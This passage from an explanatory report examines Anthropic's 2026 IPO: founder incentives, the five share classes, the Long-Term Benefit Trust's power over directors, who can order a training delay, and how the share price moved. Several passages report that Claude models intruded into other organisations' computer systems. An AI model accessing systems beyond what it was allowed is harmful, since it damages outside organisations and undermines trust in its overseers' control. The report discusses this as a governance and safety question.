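If he expects to give away 80% of the stake and doesn't care what happens to that part, his own loss is a fifth of this, about $40 million, which is still more than twice his total reported pay for 2025. So the pledge considerably weakens his personal motive for growth but doesn't remove it.

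But he presumably does care about the other 80%. Someone who plans to spend $16 billion on good causes has a reason to want it to become $30 billion, and may find that reason easier to act on than greed. The pledge changes what the money is for more than it changes his interest in having more of it. A further billion would also probably matter little to the daily life of someone who already has several. For a founder that rich, the wish to win, or a belief that Anthropic must stay ahead of less careful companies, could easily be a stronger motive than greed or charity.

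Amodei's large shareholding gives him a decent reason to avoid ordinary accidents but a weak one to avoid the disasters Anthropic says it was founded to prevent. An accident that drove away customers would cost him far more than a fine on his salary could. The founders also can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the offering, so they gain little from a brief rise in the price. However, a shareholder can't lose more than the shares are worth, while a catastrophe could do far more damage to other people than Anthropic's entire value.

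Equal pay helps a little here, because no founder earns a bigger award for arguing that a model should be released early. The founders can also all afford to resign. If Amodei left, he would lose any 2026 RSUs that hadn't vested, worth at most about $244 million at the offering price, or just over 1% of what he already owns.

None of the press reports on the filing mentions any part of Amodei's pay that depends on safety. The only conditions they describe for his RSUs are that Anthropic completes its IPO and that he stays at the company. Companies that set non-financial targets often tie them to an annual cash bonus, but he seems to have received little or no cash bonus in 2025.

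A board can tie pay to a company's mission. One of Musk's SpaceX awards, for example, depends partly on the creation of a human colony on Mars. Safety would be harder to measure, and an obvious target, such as a low number of incidents, could backfire. Anthropic found its four intrusions by searching its own records, and an executive who lost money for each one found would have a reason not to look. The bonus would also have to be very large to matter to someone who gains or loses about $200 million whenever the share price moves by 1%.

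## Who can order another delay now that the company is public?

Anthropic's managers can order another delay, and a majority of its seven directors can order one against the managers' wishes. The public investors who bought shares in November can neither order nor prevent one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the directors, and the seven founders control the election of the other three.

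### Five classes of shares

In most listed companies, each share carries one vote, and whoever has the most votes chooses the directors. Anthropic has separated voting rights from financial rights. Only two of its five classes of shares, Class A and Class N, give their owners a claim on profits.

The public bought Class A stock. Class N stock, held mainly by business partners, carries no vote unless the law requires one. Amazon and Google, both suppliers to Anthropic, therefore have no say in its general votes, though they held 14.6% and 13.4% of its stock after the offering, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

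The Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven founders, holds the single Class F share. That share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many other shares Anthropic issues. All the Class A shares together carry the remaining 49.9%. Anthropic warned in the filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

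Amodei can't use the Class F share alone, because a majority of the founders must decide how to vote it. If they can't reach a majority, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. Public investors could then affect the result, though the founders would still have votes through their own Class A shares.

The Trust has the only Class T share, which gives it no general vote but lets it elect and remove most of the directors. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which Anthropic says carry votes "only on certain limited matters".

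| Who | What they can decide | What they can't decide |
|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Whether to back or overrule the managers, and who is chief executive | Changes to the charter without the necessary shareholder votes |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | Who fills four of the seven board seats | Day-to-day management or strategy |
| Founder LLC (Class F) | Who fills the other three seats, and most general votes | Who fills the Trust's four seats |
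| Employees (Class E) | Certain limited matters, including some specified protections | General votes |
| Public investors (Class A) | General votes on which the founders are deadlocked | Anything on which most of the founders agree |
| Business partners (Class N) | Only matters on which the law gives them a vote | General votes |

Founder control is common among technology companies. Of the 31 that went public in the US in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to figures from the IPO expert Jay Ritter cited by Lichtenberg. The Trust is much more unusual, because it can outvote the founders' directors without having any economic stake in the company.

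### How the Trust works

The Trust has five seats, one of them vacant at the time of the offering. The trustees choose new members by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. They must notify the board's nominating committee before an appointment. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report reprinted by KSL. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies in which one holder controls the election of most directors, as the Trust does.

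The Trust's influence over a training run is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing explicitly states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company, choose directors who share their views, and replace those directors if they disappoint them.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes a stronger Trust that can block important decisions. The two accounts are compatible if the blocking power covers only a few fundamental matters, such as a sale of the company. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the charter that applied before the listing required Anthropic to warn the Trust before certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable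 model to someone else. The Trust could then try to stop the action through its directors. Postponing a training run doesn't resemble those actions, but starting one with weak security might worry the Trust for similar reasons.

Outsiders couldn't check the full rules in October because the trust agreement wasn't public. A separate voting agreement, which might limit which directors the Trust can appoint, wasn't public either. Zinner also notes that one of the Trust's four seats requires additional approval. If that approval has to come from the founders or the rest of the board, the Trust controls only three seats outright, one short of a majority.

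### What Delaware law allows directors to weigh

Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where directors of an ordinary company can spend money on safety but are expected to justify it as good for shareholders in the long run. Directors of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic don't need that justification, because they can pursue the company's mission and the interests of the people it affects alongside shareholders' returns (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

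The law doesn't say how much weight each of the three should get. A decision meets the standard if the directors are properly informed, have no personal conflict, and don't choose something that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. A three-month delay to protect model weights would pass easily. A decision to skip the delay to stay ahead of a competitor that the directors consider less careful would probably pass too.

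Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they need a minimum holding. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, $2 million buys:

$2,000,000 ÷ $83 ≈ 24,100 shares

Two per cent of Anthropic would cost about $30 billion at its $1.5 trillion valuation, so the listing made it far easier for shareholders to qualify to sue. A pension fund could sue because it thought Anthropic was moving too slowly, or a wealthy safety campaigner could buy enough shares to sue over it moving too fast. Both would probably lose, because the legal standard gives directors wide discretion.

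The companies whose systems Claude entered can't sue under this provision unless they own enough shares. Under Delaware law, directors owe no duty to outsiders merely because those outsiders have an interest in the public benefit. These companies would have to rely on other laws, such as those on negligence or unauthorised access to computers.

### A three-month delay

Suppose that in 2027 Anthropic's managers want to hold back a training run for three months to improve security, twice as long as the six-week delay Amodei announced in November. If such a delay had cost the company all of its 45% growth in the third quarter of 2026, the quarter's revenue would have fallen short by:

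$16.8 billion − ($16.8 billion ÷ 1.45) ≈ $5.2 billion

As with a one-month delay, the real cost would be well below this upper limit, but it could still be large enough for investors to object.

Amodei and his managers would decide first, and no known rule requires them to ask the board. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, considered the similar question of who decides whether to release a dangerous model. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board.

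The board could still intervene, because directors have final authority over a Delaware company's business. They could order the run to start on time or dismiss Amodei. The board's safety and risk committee seems the natural place to discuss such a delay first. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official.

The managers would probably win a board vote on the delay. Dario and Daniela Amodei are both directors, so if they supported the delay, its opponents would need four of the other five votes. At least three of those four would have to come from directors the Trust had chosen, and it would be strange for them to lead the opposition to spending time on safety.

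Shareholders who disliked the delay could do very little. They could propose a resolution, but the founders could defeat it, and most such resolutions only advise the board. They could vote against three of the directors, but the founders could outvote them there too. They could sue, but the legal standard is lenient toward directors. Their most practical option would be to sell their shares, which might lower the price but wouldn't restart the training.

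The suppliers' contracts may matter more than anyone's votes. Zinner writes that they govern when Anthropic can draw on financing, which deliveries release payments, and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. A delay wouldn't reduce what Anthropic owes for computing power it has already ordered. Its current reserves could easily cover a three-month delay, but a company short of cash might have to let its creditors influence the schedule. No supplier is known to have used its contract to put pressure on Anthropic.

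### If the managers don't want a delay

The harder case is when the managers want to start training and someone else thinks it is unsafe. The Trust's four directors could then order a delay without any founder's support, provided all four agreed. The Trust could replace a director who refused. Ordinary shareholders have no comparable power.

The Trust has a majority on the board only if it fills all four of its seats. In early October one was still empty because a director had resigned in May. That left six directors, three of them chosen by the Trust. Under the charter at the time, Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the Trust's three directors had voted for a delay and the other three against, he could have decided the matter, even though the Trust was created for this kind of question.

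The directors would also need good information, but they would hear about security problems mainly from the people who wanted to go ahead. They could ask for outside advice, and evaluators with access to the company would help, but a part-time director may still not learn of a problem before the training run begins.

OpenAI's history shows that directors can have the legal power to act and still fail. In November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he was back within four days, while most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute over safety. Still, Anthropic's directors could expect similar resistance if they overruled Amodei, and Anthropic now has far more money at stake than OpenAI had then.

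OpenAI has since given a safety committee explicit authority to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Altman or someone he designates still ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough. Anthropic's committee may have a similar power, but the press accounts of the prospectus don't describe one. Putting that power in writing would be useful, because a director who wants to stop something shouldn't first have to establish that the board is allowed to discuss it.

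### Is the Trust a safety body?

Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds support this view. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health organisation. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Anthropic says on the cover of the filing that the Trust is meant to include expertise in AI safety, but nothing in Lichtenberg's descriptions of the four suggests that any has specialised in it.

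The trustees' lack of a technical expert matters less than it would if they approved models themselves. Their main job is to choose directors, and someone who has run a central bank may be better than a machine learning researcher at standing up to a forceful chief executive. But the trustees also have to judge whether their directors are handling technical risks well, and without their own expert they have to rely on Anthropic or hire advisers. They could easily answer the criticism by appointing an expert to the vacant place.

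The trustees' independence is a separate concern. The founders helped select the first trustees, and trustees have since chosen their own successors. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the listing to put increasing pressure on the whole structure.

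Mowshowitz also concluded that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. He presumably means that together they could change or end its powers, since the Trust makes few decisions that anyone could reverse. Before the listing, critics worried about investors instead. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that called Anthropic's arrangement better than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. If that decision belonged to the founders and employees, it would at least be kept from people who had simply bought a lot of shares.

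Employees might not help weaken the Trust over a safety dispute. According to Anthropic, many of them signed the summer's open letter calling for a coordinated way to slow AI development. But many also own shares, and at OpenAI the staff sided with the chief executive. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure would need substantial agreement among several groups, so the founders couldn't do it quickly enough to save a particular training run. The threat of a later change could still make trustees more reluctant to confront the founders.

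### Does founder control protect safety decisions from the market?

The main argument for the Class F share is that it lets the founders accept lower profits without losing control of the company. Otherwise, an investor who thought Anthropic was wasting money on safety could gather votes, replace directors and end the delays. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the plan's purpose was insulation from outside shareholders. Anthropic wrote in the filing that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in a Reuters report reprinted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

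The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* says that the Trust and the founders' votes both keep power from whoever buys the most stock. The Trust alone would have prevented a hostile investor from taking over the board. The Class F share adds protection for the other three seats and for general votes, such as a vote on selling the company. It also protects the founders if they decide to hurry, since investors who thought Anthropic was becoming reckless would be just as unable to stop it.

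The arrangement can't remove the financial pressure, and Anthropic itself warned investors that safety could conflict with returns. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had predicted that some investors might pay less for the stock because of the directors' wider duties. A lower share price would make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares and harder to attract staff by offering them. It would also reduce the founders' wealth.

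At the listing, Amodei said that business pressure would not set the company's pace. The share structure makes this easier to believe, since outside investors can't force him to speed up. But they also can't hold him to what he said, so the structure doesn't make it a commitment. The delay he announced eleven days later is better evidence than the statement, because it required a sacrifice.

The founders' protection will end when the Class F share disappears, which happens once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the Founder LLC for 90 days. Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders will need longer to replace the directors they elect. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, which makes the Trust's lack of AI safety specialists a bigger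 problem in the long term than it is now. Even if the Trust's share also disappeared, the directors would have to follow the company's public benefit rules.

### Why Anthropic wants the whole industry to slow down

In its August account, Anthropic distinguished two kinds of "pacing". Within a company, pacing means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict. Across the industry, it means arrangements that stop competitors from cutting corners to get ahead of one another.

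The three-month delay shows why Anthropic wants both. If Anthropic stopped alone, it could lose its entire lead over its nearest competitor. The world's most capable model might then belong to a company with weaker safeguards, and would arrive about as soon as it would have without the delay. If both companies stopped for three months, Anthropic would keep its lead and both would have more time to work on safety.

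Each company would still do better commercially by continuing to train while the other stopped, so an agreement has to include a way to catch cheating. Anthropic therefore says that industry-wide pacing must be verifiable and needs coordination between government and industry. It also wants the mechanism to be lawful. Competitors that privately agree to hold back their products can violate antitrust law, which is one good reason to involve the government.

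One weakness of this argument is that every company can use it at the same time, and then nobody slows down. It also assumes that Anthropic's lead is good for safety, which is harder to accept after its own models broke into other organisations' computers. And some precautions are worth taking whatever competitors do. If Anthropic's weights are easy to steal, for example, any better model it rushes to train may be stolen.

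Anthropic's pauses in 2026 show that it has done more alone than the argument implies. Mowshowitz had concluded in October that the only measure it would adopt alone was embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company and check what it is doing. They cause little delay compared with a long pause, and an industry-wide agreement would probably need something like them to check compliance.

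None of this commits Anthropic to a longer delay. A company at the front of the industry can wait a few weeks without losing its lead, but waiting three months might let a competitor overtake it. Amodei would be the first to decide whether to take that risk.

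## Did the disclosures affect the share sale?

The disclosures had no visible effect on the share sale. Anthropic sold more shares than planned, at a higher price than advertised, and raised more money than any company had before in an IPO. But it's impossible to tell from the sale what the intrusions or the training delay cost Anthropic. The shares weren't yet trading when it reported the intrusions or published the prospectus. By the time trading began, so much else was moving AI shares that even a fairly large effect could have gone unnoticed.

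### From $2 trillion to $83 a share

Anthropic's last private funding round, in May 2026, valued the company at $965 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the figure under discussion for the IPO was about $2 trillion in August, roughly 30 times Anthropic's annual revenue at the time, and still close to that in late September. In Parekh's account, the high end later dropped to $1.5 trillion, and large investors pushed for about $1 trillion after technology shares fell sharply in early November.

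On 9 November, banks received a draft that offered about 867 million shares at $70 to $80 each. Anthropic withdrew it within hours, saying the pricing details were inaccurate. The next day it filed terms of 825 million shares at $70 to $78, which would have raised about $5 billion less at the top of the range.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026) reported orders for about six times the shares on offer, and Ehsan's *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders* (2026) put the eventual total at nearly $500 billion. These orders aren't binding, and investors pad them because they expect to receive only a fraction. The investor Paul Kedrosky once bid for the whole of Facebook's IPO. His *Anthropic and the IPO Oversubscription Myth* (2026) calls such figures almost meaningless as a measure of real demand, since the banks choose the size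 of the sale, collect the orders and then leak the result.

The final price of $83 was 6% above the top of the range. That is somewhat better evidence of demand, but The Straits Times points out that some companies start with a cautious range because they expect orders to push the price up.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the banks had used their option to buy another 147 million shares, bringing the IPO's final total to 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion. Seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought a further $26 billion of non-voting stock at the same price. SpaceX, the previous record holder, had raised $86.2 billion in June, including its banks' extra shares (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*).

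The founders also sold some of their own stock. Dina reports that the seven together offered 23.6 million shares, and Anthropic's totals show that selling shareholders sold exactly that many, for about $1.96 billion. If each founder sold the same number, Dario Amodei received about $280 million for just over 1% of his holding.

### The first two weeks of trading

| Date | Price | Amount | Compared with $83 |
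|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | First trade | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November | Close | $97.17 | +17% |
| 20 November | Close | About $88.90 | +7% |
| About 25 November | Trading price | $81.91 | −1% |
| Before 2 December | Lowest since listing | $73.85 | −11% |
| 2 December | Close | $111.78 | +35% |
| 3 December | Highest since listing | $123.18 | +48% |

The 34% jump that made the headlines didn't last long. The price was near $97 within about half an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), on a day when the Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3%. A 17% gain on the first day is also quite ordinary. US IPOs have averaged nearly a fifth since 1980, mainly because banks tend to set the price low enough to leave buyers a profit. At the first day's closing price, Anthropic and its founders would have raised about $16 billion more:

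1.127 billion × ($97.17 − $83) ≈ $16 billion

*Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a lower valuation than the $1.49 trillion reported at the offering price, but only because it uses a narrower share count.

The shares fell 8.5% on the second day, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic closes US$ 93.5 billion IPO and shares fall 8.5%* (2026) reported. The following week they dropped below $83, so for a time buyers in the IPO had the kind of loss that section 11 covers. The shares then recovered quickly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gives a closing price of $119.68 for 3 December, but the article was published about three hours before the market closed, so that was probably the price at the time of publication.

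### Why the price can't isolate the disclosures

Economists would normally approach this with an event study, which compares how far a share moved on some piece of news with how far it would probably have moved anyway. The researcher uses several months of earlier prices to estimate how strongly the share responds to the whole market, a number called beta. In the simplest version, the part of the movement left for the news to explain is:

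abnormal return = actual return − (beta × market return)

If a share has a beta of 1.5 and the market falls 2% on the day of the news, the share should fall by about 3%. If it falls by 5% instead, the abnormal return is −2%. The researcher then checks whether an abnormal return of that size is unusual for that share on a day without news.

To do this for Anthropic, a researcher would need a price from before the news, a day when the news was new, and no other important news on that day. The IPO offers none of these. The shares were not yet trading on an exchange on 30 July, 9 September or 26 October. By the time they were, the intrusions had been public for months, and the prospectus that described them also contained the accounts and very large spending commitments.

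Anthropic's shares have also been too volatile for a test like this to work well. By 3 December they had traded on only ten days, which included a fall of 8.5% and gains of about 11% and 7%. Suppose the typical daily movement is 7% even after subtracting the market's share of it. Researchers usually want an effect about twice that size before they rule out chance:

2 × 7% = 14%, and 0.14 × $1.49 trillion ≈ $210 billion

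The intrusions could have cost shareholders $100 billion in a single day and the test might still have missed it.

Another problem, which more data wouldn't solve, is that an event study subtracts the market's movement. *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the November sell-off partly to fears of stricter AI regulation after the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections. If the summer's incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI made regulation more likely, they lowered the price of every AI company, and an event study would subtract much of that effect.

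The fall in the wider market could account for the whole drop in Anthropic's valuation from $2 trillion to $1.49 trillion, even if the safety disclosures had no effect. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, many of them technology firms, had lost 13% since early October. A company whose value moves twice as much as the index, which is plausible for a young AI developer, would have lost about 26%, and Anthropic's valuation fell by 25.5%. The match is partly luck, because the sensitivity is a guess and nobody had bought shares at the $2 trillion valuation.

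### Would July and September give a cleaner test?

In principle, the disclosures would affect the share sale. Anthropic's announcements of 30 July and 9 September were almost entirely about the intrusions, so they were separate from its accounts.

The available prices are much weaker evidence, though, because shares in a private company change hands rarely and the parties often keep the terms to themselves. The Straits Times reports that some early investors were offering their stakes through special purpose vehicles, which are funds set up to hold a single investment. These funds typically charge fees, so two prices a week apart may differ for reasons unrelated to Anthropic.

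Parekh's figures put the valuation discussed for the IPO at about $2 trillion in August, after the first announcement, and close to $2 trillion in late September, after the second and more critical one. So the intrusions evidently didn't scare investors away. But these figures were hopes and asking prices, not trades, and they are far too rounded to show a discount of 5% or even 10%.

Markets that let people bet on a company's value before it lists could be more accurate. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO Draws $10 Billion-Plus Orders, Pricing at Top of Range* (2026) relays a social media post saying that traders on one such platform, Liquid, valued Anthropic at $1.7 trillion on 17 November. At the first day's close, the company was worth about $1.74 trillion, counting options and stock awards. If Liquid's traders used a similar share count, their valuation was within 3% of that figure.

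A good test would compare prices like these just before and just after the 9 September announcement, and subtract the change in a similar market for OpenAI. Price changes in July would be harder to interpret because OpenAI had disclosed its own, larger break-in nine days before Anthropic's first report. Traders may already have marked down both companies, and some may have found Anthropic's incidents reassuringly small by comparison. Nobody is known to have published such a test for either date, and it would only be worth doing if enough people were trading at the time.

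### The delay that Amodei announced during trading

The shares already had a market price when Amodei announced the six-week delay to pre-training on 30 November. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) put them at about $92 shortly before trading opened that day. They closed at about $111 on 1 December, up around 20% in two days.

Other events may explain the rise in Anthropic's shares, so it does not show that investors liked the delay. MSCI, which compiles share indexes that many funds copy, was due to add Anthropic on 1 December, and those funds then have to buy the shares regardless of their opinion of the company. Anthropic also published its cryptography results on 30 November. Other AI shares were rising as well. *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026) compares Anthropic's gain with 23% for CoreWeave and 18% for Nebius, which rent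 computing power to AI developers.

The rise makes it unlikely that investors saw the delay as a disaster. Any damage to the share price was small enough for index fund buying and a good week for AI to offset it.

### What analysts and investors said

Most of the published arguments for and against the shares were about growth, supply and the market's mood. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Needham, an investment bank that wasn't among the 22 selling the shares, started its coverage with a buy rating and a price target of $150. By 2 December, Moadel counted 14 analysts recommending buying and three recommending holding, with an average target of about $131. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* quotes a comment that blamed the volatility on "wildly different opinions" about how profitable Anthropic would become.

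The pessimists worried mostly about more shares reaching the market. Moadel mentions a $75 million sale by Anthropic's chief financial officer and the end of the 180-day period in which insiders can't sell most of their stock. EconoTimes reports that holders of up to 303 million restricted securities may be free to sell on 15 December.

On 23 November, Anthropic's shares fell while AI infrastructure shares surged. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, pointed to the company's governance as well as the supply of shares. Investors may have slightly discounted the shares because of a governance structure meant partly to protect safety decisions, but they also dislike founder control at companies with no safety mission.

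Nolan made the most direct connection between safety and the market. She wrote that November's worries added to earlier fears about AI safety, which Anthropic itself had often voiced. Those fears were about AI in general, not the four intrusions.

Named investors who bought because of Anthropic's safety record are hard to find. Anthropic made the clearest appeal to such investors in its prospectus, which urged buyers "not to think of your purchase in purely transactional terms" (Financial Times, quoted by Dina). There is a reasonable commercial case for buying on safety grounds, because if governments impose strict safety rules, a company that already has good safeguards will have less to change than its competitors. But that case depends on Anthropic's safeguards being better than its competitors', and the intrusions are evidence against that.

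Some investors may even take dangerous abilities as a good sign, because a model that can break into a company without help is also very good at a kind of work that customers will pay for. The shares reached their record high three days after Anthropic announced that one of its models had found a new attack on some lattice cryptography. EconoTimes reported the two events together but didn't show that one caused the other.

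The people most worried about AI incidents may also have had little influence on the price. An investor who thinks the shares are too dangerous to own doesn't order any, and because orders were six times the supply, the banks easily found other buyers. Sam Altman, whose company plans its own IPO for 2027, said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). He has an interest in saying so, but the orders for Anthropic's shares support his claim.

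### Did customers react?

Customers are in one respect a better guide than shareholders, because they were paying Anthropic before, during and after the disclosures. The company publishes a revenue run rate, which it calculates by annualizing the latest 28 days of usage fees and the latest month of subscriptions. If customers had cut back after the July report, this figure should have reflected it within weeks.

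The run rate was $65 billion at the end of July, $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion at the end of October. That is growth of about 4.5% a month in August and September, and 14% in October:

(71 ÷ 65)^½ − 1 ≈ 4.5%, and (81 ÷ 71) − 1 ≈ 14%

Growth was much slower in the two months after Anthropic first disclosed the intrusions. Some customers may have hesitated, but a summer lull or the company's shortage of computing power could explain the slowdown just as well. Growth also tripled in October, right after the harsher September account, which would be odd if the intrusions had been driving customers away. A few cautious customers, such as banks or hospitals, could still have held back without a visible effect on total revenue if many new customers made up the difference.

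The seven partners that bought $26 billion of stock know Anthropic well, but they aren't impartial judges of its safety. Most of them sell it chips or computing power, or make the chips it uses, so they profit from its growth whether or not its models are safe. An insurer's assessment would be more useful, because the insurer would have to price the risk of another intrusion. No insurer is known to have published such a price for Claude.
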